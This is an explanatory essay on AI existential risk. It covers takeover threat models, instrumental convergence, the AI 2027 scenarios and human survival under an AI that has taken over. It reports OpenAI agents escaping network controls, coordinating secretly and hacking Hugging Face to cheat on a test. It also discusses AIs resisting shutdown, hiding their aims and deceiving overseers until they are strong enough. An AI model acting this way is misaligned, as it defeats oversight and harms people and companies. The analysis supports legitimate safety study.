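The case for expecting such an AI rests on five claims: people build AI that is far more capable than they are, its goals differ from theirs, most goals give it a reason to gain power, it can defeat people, and they don't stop it in time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided a similar argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

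In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. All the premises concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | All premises so far | Superforecasters | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
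| It is possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
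| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's estimate is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also tried low and high guesses for every premise and got results from about 0.1% to 40%. His figure is often taken for the chance of extinction, but his fifth premise is about disempowerment, and disempowered people might survive.

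The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous AI and how hard it would be to make it safe, but much more optimistic about what would happen next. Most of the disagreement is over whether people would contain an AI that had begun to seize power. When Good Judgment asked them directly for the chance that all six premises were true, they said 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. The product of the median answers doesn't have to match the median answer to the combined question, but the gap is also consistent with a criticism of the method. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that dividing the risk into steps may bias people towards low estimates. He preferred to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Carlsmith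 tried a version with only three premises and still got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to the longer version by then.

### Why a clever AI might want the wrong things

Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build planning AIs, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. Companies have since started selling general agents, so this doubt has weakened. The next claim, that the AI's goals would differ from people's, is harder to test.

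The argument starts from what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith's example is a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing and doesn't lead it to try to win. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a superintelligence to become kind simply by being wise. But it is only about what is possible, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice, a point he credits to David Chalmers.

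The AI that turns everything into paperclips illustrates the same thesis. In his exchange with Barak under Aaronson and Barak's post, Yudkowsky explained that paperclips stand for any outcome that people would find worthless, however complicated the goal behind it. Many readers have instead taken the example as a prediction that a superintelligence would have one absurd obsession. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with thousands of desires, 90% of which it could easily satisfy, while the other 10% would use up all the nearby galaxies. An AI's goals can therefore be many and complicated, but people would die as a side effect only if at least one of those goals were very hard to satisfy.

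Yudkowsky also argued that goals under which people live happily are so rare among all possible goals that training wouldn't produce one by chance. Aaronson objected that this treats an AI as if it were drawn at random from a space of possible minds. He thought the AIs people are likely to build are so far from a random sample that thinking of them as one isn't even useful as a guide. He compared them to the functions computer scientists care about, which lack many properties that nearly all functions have. His objection removes one reason to expect disaster but gives no reason to expect safety, and he concluded only that nobody knows.

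Training could still go wrong in ordinary ways. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target. Governments pursue economic output because they can't measure human flourishing directly, and an AI trained on such a measure might push it much further than any government could. Carlsmith thought that most visible power-seeking might not be so hard to train away and that tests would reveal many problems before release. He expected companies to release some dangerous systems anyway, because the systems had hidden their aims or were too profitable to hold back.

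### Why most goals reward power

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI would have reasons to seek some of the same things whatever its final goal. Growiec and Prettner list four, which are keeping itself and its goals intact, acquiring resources, becoming more efficient, and learning or improving its technology. An AI that has been switched off can't make paperclips, cure diseases or win at chess, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it hated no one. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

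A small example shows why the thesis seems plausible. Suppose an AI must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to being switched off. The right door leads to a room from which the AI can reach any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the right door is the better choice in three cases out of four. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind.

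In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes how far such proofs support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. The example has two obvious gaps. It treats all goals as equally likely, which Aaronson denied, and choosing a door with more options behind it is very different from overthrowing governments. An AI that wants only to finish today's task before it is switched off tonight has little reason to seek that kind of power. The thesis is most convincing for goals that have no natural end and stretch far into the future, so it matters a great deal whether companies build AIs with such goals.

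### Whether it could win, and whether people would stop it

Carlsmith suggests several ways an AI could gain power, many of them peaceful. It could sell useful services, pay or persuade people to work for it, influence politics, and develop better technology. Copies of it might cooperate more easily than human groups do. In an open conflict, people might have no single location to retaliate against. But people built the world's infrastructure for their own use, and an AI that depended on it would need their cooperation for some time.

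People might also learn from early failures. Carlsmith expected AIs to cause smaller disasters first, for example by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and thought people might contain them and then change laws and products. He pointed out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power and that societies have largely refused to clone humans. The gap between his fourth and fifth premises is also large. The $1 trillion of damage in the fourth is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, and the world could recover from that.

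He gave three main reasons why this learning might fail. AI could improve too quickly for people to respond. Safety measures could make cautious companies less competitive than reckless ones. And an AI with distant goals could behave well for years, until getting caught would have few consequences.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these failures are close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence made with methods like today's would kill everyone. Companies adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals into it, so nobody knows what goals it has. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence's final goals would be strange and that people would be in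 the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers normally learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Growiec and Prettner accept this reasoning and write that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Engineers can test weaker AIs as often as they like, so the argument works only if those lessons don't carry over to an AI strong enough to defeat humanity. That might happen, since an AI has a reason to behave well only until it is that strong. But Yudkowsky and Soares need the lessons to fail almost every time. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares had agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low".

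Part of the difference arises because they answer different questions. Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that by 2070 nobody can build such AIs or has much reason to. If people can build them by then and have good reason to, his other figures imply a risk of about 10%. That is still far from near certainty, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how well people can correct their mistakes.

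### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provided some real evidence about these premises. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed most of this to a very capable research model that it had not released.

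METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

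OpenAI told reporters that the agents were trying to cheat on a test by looking for answers online (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*). The incident is a fairly good small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The agents' goal was modest, but they sought internet access and other people's computers because these helped them achieve it, not because they wanted power for its own sake.

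The Hugging Face breach also shows how people can miss a warning. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using a message board to move through the network. They decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI later found that the behaviour had begun more than two months before the break-in and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

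Other findings are more reassuring. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it also let outsiders investigate and announced plans for tighter network controls and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. This is the kind of correction Carlsmith hoped for. The agents were cheating on a test, and nothing they did came close to disempowering anyone. The incident therefore supports the claim that AIs will take power they weren't given when it helps with a task, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could keep that power against determined opposition.

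### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, presents the takeover argument as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In late 2027, its researchers find evidence that their best model is misaligned. A Chinese rival is only a few months behind, and a small committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to continue.

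In the "race" ending, they carry on with superficial fixes. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to people. Both governments fear falling behind, so they let their AIs build robots and factories. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people, and they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunt down the survivors.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the suspect model and brings in outside experts. Together they build AIs whose reasoning people can read, and eventually an aligned superintelligence. People survive and become very rich, but the committee has enormous power over how the future turns out. AI 2027 does not offer this ending as a plan. The ending still includes superintelligence within months, and it depends on a good deal of luck.

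Early in 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of its predictions about the general course of events were on track. At that pace, the two and a half years between the scenario's publication and its turning point would become nearly four, so the committee would meet in early 2029. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, though it suggests that the dates may be too early. But the grades cover only the scenario's early events. They show that the authors had a fair idea of how fast AI would improve, which is weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would do once it controlled the world.

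### Mixed motives, rival AIs and slow factories

Barak thought an AI would have reasons to conserve people. He wrote that most humans would recoil from a goal that used up all the Earth's resources, and that they have learned, with difficulty, to protect other species. He also argued that no intelligence can see very far ahead, so an AI that wanted to last for centuries would avoid destroying something it might need later, much as a university looks after its endowment.

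Another commenter, Paul, replied that the AI could keep its options open with fewer resources by maintaining a small zoo or a store of DNA, and that free people would always be a danger because they might build a rival. This is a good reply to the argument from usefulness, since an AI could keep people available without letting them flourish. The reply is weaker if the AI cares about people even slightly for their own sake. Such an AI might still take over, but it would have some reason to let people live, so mixed motives count against extinction much more than against takeover.

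Some people hope instead that many AIs with different goals would keep one another in check. Growiec and Prettner doubt this because software is easy to copy. An AI with a small lead could run on more and more hardware and use it to improve itself, until it dominated the others. They add that people would probably fare badly even if the rivals stayed evenly matched. Carlsmith notes that misaligned AIs with fairly different aims might also work together against people, as the two AIs do in the race ending.

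Neither reply rules out a balance of power. An AI's copies need chips to run on, and rival companies and governments own those chips and have strong reasons to protect them. The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence either way. Hundreds of agents did cooperate when they were supposed to be isolated, but they were working on similar tests and had little to compete for.

Physical bottlenecks are the best reason to doubt that extinction would be sudden. Some experiments take time no matter how quickly an AI thinks, and an AI needs power stations, chip factories and people to repair them. If it killed everyone before robots could do that work, it would soon stop running. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow roughly as fast as computing hardware has improved, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. At 30% a year, the number of robots would take about 26 years to grow a thousandfold.

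Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would find faster methods, and that it could also wait. It would only have to seem helpful while people built the robots for it, as they do in AI 2027 and in Critch and Tsimerman's story about AIs. Bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect a delay, but they don't guarantee safety. Still, a delay of 10 or 20 years would matter a great deal, because people would have that long to notice something was wrong, and the AI would have to deceive them the whole time without making a mistake.

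## Humans kept alive by an AI they do not control: zoos, reserves and pets

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI that has taken over the world keeps some people alive. Unlike a benevolent dictator, it keeps them because it wants to have them, perhaps as a curiosity or because someone else will pay for them, and it does only what that purpose requires for them.

A benevolent AI ruler and an AI zookeeper would respond differently if people asked for something that took a lot of resources, such as a second planet to live on. The ruler would agree if the planet made people better off and nobody else needed it more. The zookeeper would see no reason to agree, because it would already have the humans it wanted to keep.

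An AI could keep people in a reserve, leaving them the Earth, or part of it, and mostly ignoring them. In a zoo, it would move them somewhere that takes fewer resources to maintain and manage their lives. If it treats them as pets, it may also alter them to suit itself. It could also turn them into uploads, or store the contents of their brains without running them. People would be disempowered in every case, and many would regard uploading and storage as death.

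### Why indifference would be enough to kill

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no feelings about humanity might still destroy it. The AI could use the energy stored in plants, animals and people. Even if it didn't, it might surround the Sun with machines that collect its light (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze. Soares added that killing people might be easier than guarding against any rival they built.

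Soares also says that cows are still around partly because nobody can turn their matter into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and those no longer needed for work survived because some people enjoy having them. An AI could keep people for the same reason, but only if it liked having people more than whatever else it could make from the same matter. Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AI like that.

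In 2024, Yudkowsky put a price on leaving the Earth its sunlight. The Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it catches

(6,400 ÷ (2 × 150,000,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. A gap in the Dyson sphere would cost the AI that share of its energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury company LVMH, is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the solar system was too big for an AI to need the Earth. He added that people couldn't pay for the light with their work, because the AI could produce more with it than they could.

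The comparison shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily save people just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, so the outcome depends on whether the AI wants people alive at all. If it does, it could keep them alive with a much smaller share. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, while the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Even if the AI wasted 99% of the energy it used to make food, the equivalent share of Arnault's fortune would be less than 4 cents.

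### How little kindness it would take

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to Soares's post centred on how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because the fastest way to industrialise the Earth would also make it uninhabitable. He thought a more careful approach would take perhaps a month longer. Humanity already spends far more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on causes such as protecting nature. On these estimates, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything the AI could gain from people's atoms.

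Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which a delay of a few days could mean total defeat for one of them. A weak AI might also kill many people to win a conflict or carry out a threat. Or an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre.

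He was less worried that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. Another commenter pointed out that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. This is a good answer if the AI is already secure, but it is less convincing if the AI has only just won.

Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no concern for people at all. He accepted that people might get a small future on an asteroid or in a zoo run by aliens. The remaining question was how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, which he and Christiano argued about in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

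Christiano's main evidence was that people, the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, care a little about what weaker creatures want. AIs learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind. In Soares's summary, one example might justify a 50% chance that the next kind of mind will be similar, and the peculiarities of human evolution might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

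The way people treat animals is less encouraging than it sounds. One reader wrote that he loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without any chickens. People also spend far more on eating chickens than on protecting them. Christiano can answer that people gain something from eating chickens, while a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by killing people. His argument is strongest once the AI has the resources of many stars. Early on, the Earth may be nearly all it has, and farming alone takes up about a third of the land.

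### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Ryan Greenblatt gave numerical estimates for these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumed a takeover by misaligned AIs and asked what would happen to the people alive at the time. He counted people as dead if an AI changed them into someone very different without their consent, but not if they agreed to become uploads. He defined extinction as the takeover leading to everyone's death, in this sense, within 300 years.

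The greatest danger in his estimate is industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. He gave an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight wish to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, be racing one another, or simply never get round to it. This gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

so people would be safe from the expansion in about 70% of cases. He raised this to about 75%, because some AIs might care a lot about people and others might not want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25%, a large fraction of people would die, and in 15% everyone would.

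Greenblatt added a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He added another 5% because killing everyone might help the AIs to win or to keep their power. The three figures add up to 24%, which he rounded to 25%. (The 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone, but at this level of precision that hardly matters.) In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore

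0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about 4 billion people.

Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. But if he is roughly right, most takeovers end with some people alive under AIs they can't remove. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, his figures imply a 2.5% chance of extinction and a 7.5% chance that people survive without power, so something like a zoo or a reserve would be three times as likely as extinction. Conditions there might be grim, because sparing the whole Earth takes more resources than sparing the people on it. An AI that cared only slightly might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads.

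The estimate depends heavily on the 85%. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. He argued that making an AI care about people for their own sake would take very successful alignment work, and that an AI aligned that well probably wouldn't have taken over. If 12.5%, the midpoint of his range, replaces the 85% and the second step stays the same, people would be safe from industrial expansion in about 10% of cases.

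The same reader gave an example of an AI whose slight concern for people would make it a zookeeper. The AI loses one unit of value for every person it kills. It gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself, but only 10 from each star it gives to people. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give them even one star to use as they liked.

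But 8 million stars may be too few. If the AI could reach 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a billionth of those stars would be 2 trillion. Greenblatt thought the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of its future resources by delaying long enough to save people. This AI would accept the delay only if the loss were 250,000 times smaller than a billionth. Whether slight concern is enough depends on how slight it is, and nobody knows how to measure that in an AI that doesn't exist yet.

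Levin, responding to Greenblatt's estimate, doubted that an AI would kill about half of humanity. He gave a 63% chance that superintelligence, with or without a takeover, kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He argued that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill the rest. He compared this to fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half of those on board.

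Levin concluded that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure follows if every takeover falls into the two deadlier groups and those in the middle group kill half of all people, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. If he calculated it this way, he gave almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone. His argument suggests that an AI is unlikely to stop partway through killing everyone, but it doesn't rule out an AI so far ahead of humans that resistance never threatens it.

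Soares thinks it matters little whether an AI kills humans or keeps them in a zoo, because humanity loses nearly all of its possible future either way. Greenblatt also wrote that whether a takeover kills 25% or 90% of people shouldn't much change what anyone does now. Another commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care more about whether their families will die than about who gets distant galaxies. That is a good reason not to tell the public that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, even if the case for preventing one is much the same whether or not it would.

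### Paying the AI to spare people

People might try to make a deal with the AI before it became too strong. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it was a superintelligence, and they don't expect it to have a human sense of honour. Some writers have therefore looked for someone powerful enough to reward the AI on humanity's behalf.

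One reason an AI might keep humans alive is to trade with aliens. An AI that spreads through space might eventually meet other civilisations, and some of them might pay for living humans or for stored copies of their brains. Yudkowsky has said he sometimes mentions this possibility, with the sale happening a billion years from now. There may be many alien civilisations, so only a few would need to care, but they would have to care about humans in particular. The reader who disputed Greenblatt's 85% noted that even kind aliens might be just as pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other sort.

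The other candidate is humanity itself, in a world where things went better. Matolcsi (2024) described the plan in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*:

1. People who succeed in building an aligned superintelligence later use it to simulate many worlds in which a misaligned AI has just taken over.
2. If a simulated AI commits itself to letting people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, it receives ten real planets. It has to make the commitment before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
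3. If it harms people, or tries to find out first, the best it can expect is a server to run on.
4. A misaligned AI in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares people too.

Let *s* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is and loses one if it isn't. Sparing them is worthwhile if

10*s* > 1 − *s*,

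which means that *s* has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%. That is for an AI that wants as many planets as possible. One that mainly wants to survive would have even more reason to cooperate, since it has little use for one more planet.

This is a form of acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post, and Bostrom discussed a version of it in *Superintelligence*. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and also suggests that the AI might be in a simulation that tests its benevolence. Matolcsi also hopes that a future AI will read his own post and take it as evidence that people would keep their side of the trade.

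Soares had already argued against the idea that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Matolcsi answers three further objections that Soares made in the comments on that post.

The first concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes happen in different branches of reality. Suppose humanity's success from here would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would succeed, and its people could hardly trade for even a single star for the other branches. Matolcsi replies that the count could start 200 years ago, when the outcome was more open.

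Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess the goals of an AI in another branch. Matolcsi answered that they wouldn't need to, because they would give each simulated AI planets to use for its own goals. Finally, Soares thought that the survivors would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi replied that a few willing people could provide the resources from their own share, and that he intended to be one of them.

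They disagreed most about whether an AI in the real world could tell that it wasn't in a simulation. Soares argued that the survivors wouldn't know exactly which worlds had gone wrong, so they would have to spread their simulations over an enormous number of plausible ones. An AI that understood this would conclude that hardly any simulation matched its own world, and *s* would be close to zero. Matolcsi thought a young AI was unlikely to understand such things better than the superintelligences running the simulations. The 9% threshold is easy to calculate, but no one has a reliable way to estimate *s*, so it would be unwise to rely on the plan.

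A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, an AI may have many distant counterparts that reason as it does. It could treat its own kindness to weaker beings as evidence that those counterparts are being kind too, including to things it values. This involves neither simulations nor payment. Christiano thought it was enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about people. Soares said the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he had looked at it closely.

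Even if one of these trades worked, humans would get very little. Matolcsi asks only for the Earth, and the AI could take the rest of the universe. Under his plan, the successful worlds would also give up planets that they could have filled with happy people, so he admits that someone who wants as much happiness as possible should reject it.

### Edited humans and fates worse than death

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's slight concern would save people in any form they would recognise. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, they compare such an AI to human conservationists. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they could, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans could likewise want to change them. People have already changed their pets, breeding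 pugs with flat faces that leave many of them struggling to breathe.

Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways in which an AI could care about people and still ruin their lives. They offer these as illustrations and not as predictions:

- It grants every wish, and humanity dies out when someone wishes for that.
- It gives people everything they seem to want, including revenge.
- It holds them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
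- It lets them change, but steers them towards its own strange tastes.
- It decides that all animals count almost equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.
- It turns people into uploads and leaves them alone, and the first to master the system rule the others until the stars die out.

Christiano found this unconvincing. In a comment on Soares's post, he wrote that if people tried to help a weaker species and its members hated the help, most people would try something else. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of what those creatures wanted, because they could ask. Another commenter added that an AI afraid of doing harm could leave people alone.

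Both replies assume that the AI cares about what people want. An AI could instead care about having people, as a collector cares about having stamps, and then it would have no reason to ask what they want. The way humans care about animals mixes the two. A vet who treats an injured fox is trying to help the fox, but a breeder who selects pugs for flatter faces isn't helping the pugs. Christiano's evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that an AI would keep some humans alive than to the claim that it would treat them well.

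The worst outcomes come from an AI whose interest in people is hostile. A commenter in the same discussion asked why an AI with a tiny wish to respect weaker beings wouldn't also have a tiny wish to watch its enemies suffer or to exercise power over them. From a purely selfish point of view, he thought he might prefer to be killed. Greenblatt also considered that an AI might make people suffer, or threaten to, to put pressure on someone who cares about them. He thought active hostility of any kind was unlikely, but did not rule it out.

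Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was disputing only the claim that it would be indifferent to them. There are some grounds for thinking kindness is more likely than cruelty, since companies train AIs to be helpful and have no reason to train them to be cruel. But the small share of resources needed to keep people alive is less reassuring here, because if an AI could keep everyone alive and content with a trillionth of its resources, it could also keep them alive and in pain with no more than that.

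## Permanent authoritarian rule and surveillance

People could also permanently lose their influence to other people. Two different scenarios of this kind are both called *1984*, after George Orwell's novel. In Tegmark's version, the rulers forbid superintelligence. In the version most writers now worry about, the rulers want the most capable AI they can get, because it would let them watch everyone and rule without depending on other people.

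The two states would have different weaknesses. Tegmark's rulers have given up advanced AI, the strongest tool for staying in power. They have to enforce the ban with weaker AI and human officials, some of whom may stop believing in it or see a profit in breaking it. The other state's rulers have to trust the advanced AI they use to stay in power.

Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia resembles the second version but is less extreme. It doesn't require superintelligence, and companies as well as governments carry out the surveillance, so there may be no dictator. It also needn't be permanent. But it would give a would-be dictator a large head start, since most of the surveillance systems would already be running.

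### The case for watching everyone

The best argument for something like Tegmark's surveillance state is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Nuclear bombs take rare materials and a large industrial effort to build, but if anyone could have made one at home, civilisation might not have survived their discovery.

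Laws and punishments wouldn't be enough against a black ball of that kind, because a few people want mass destruction and don't care what happens to them. If one person in a million is like this, there are 8,000 of them among 8 billion people. To stop them all, states would have to catch anyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. AI systems check recordings from the tag's cameras and microphones and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. For 8 billion people that is $1.12 trillion a year, well under half of what governments spend on their armed forces.

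False alarms would be a bigger problem than money. Suppose the AI flags all 8,000 plotters but also one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people to stop each real attacker.

The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it isn't clear we have to assume technology will keep developing. The first objection is weak if one person is enough to cause a catastrophe, since "few" could still mean thousands. The second is stronger, because societies could decide not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and enforcing that might take much less surveillance. For superintelligence, governments could monitor chip factories and large data centres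 instead of everyone, at least as long as building it takes enormous amounts of computing power.

Bostrom offers one reason to build the panopticon but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* made this point in his defence, after the essay had treated surveillance as his "one-size-fits-all antidote". Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. He has also discussed "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a state builds the surveillance system in advance but leaves it switched off until an emergency. A future tyrant could then switch it on by declaring one.

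Bostrom's argument also implies a need for strong global governance, because an attack could come from any country that refused to watch its citizens. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this solution could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could overcome. He worries that states could unite around surveillance in the same way in response to climate change or engineered diseases.

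### How dictatorships have ended

Caplan made his case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China kept their ruling parties but became much less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors didn't want to continue the terror. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan had described a dilemma for totalitarian states. They last only if their future leaders keep believing in the system, but as long as freer countries exist, they must either expose those leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously far behind.

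Four common causes of a dictatorship's decline are the ruler's death, helpers who disobey, workers who stop working, and rivals abroad. AI could weaken all four, though some much sooner than others.

A ruler could leave behind AIs that continue to pursue the ruler's aims or consult an upload of the ruler. This would remove the risk that a successor loses faith in those aims, but only if the AIs are aligned with the ruler. Some regimes may not need AI to survive a succession. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and remains one of the most repressive states in the world.

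Subordinates have stopped several dictators at the last moment by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent elite troops to Moscow to seize power, but the troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that AI would remove this limit. He is right about the limit, but removing it takes robots as well as software. An AI can read every message and decide whom to arrest, but until machines can also make the arrests, a dictator needs police officers, though perhaps fewer of them. A ruler who replaces a million soldiers with copies of one AI also takes on a new risk, because a single flaw or successful hack could turn the whole army against the ruler at once.

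Workers have power because a country can't run without them. In 1980, strikes forced Poland's communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this bargaining power gradually as machines take over their jobs. It would probably last longer than the other domestic checks, since a dictator who could replace every clerk would still need miners, electricians and people to repair the machines.

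Rival countries are the last check on an authoritarian state. Allied armies destroyed the Nazi regime, and the wealth of the West helped to convince Soviet leaders that their system had failed. A state with a large lead in AI might escape both kinds of pressure. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that such a state could outgrow every other country without a war by claiming unowned resources in the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Other countries would have some bargaining power before that happened, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and several countries have nuclear weapons.

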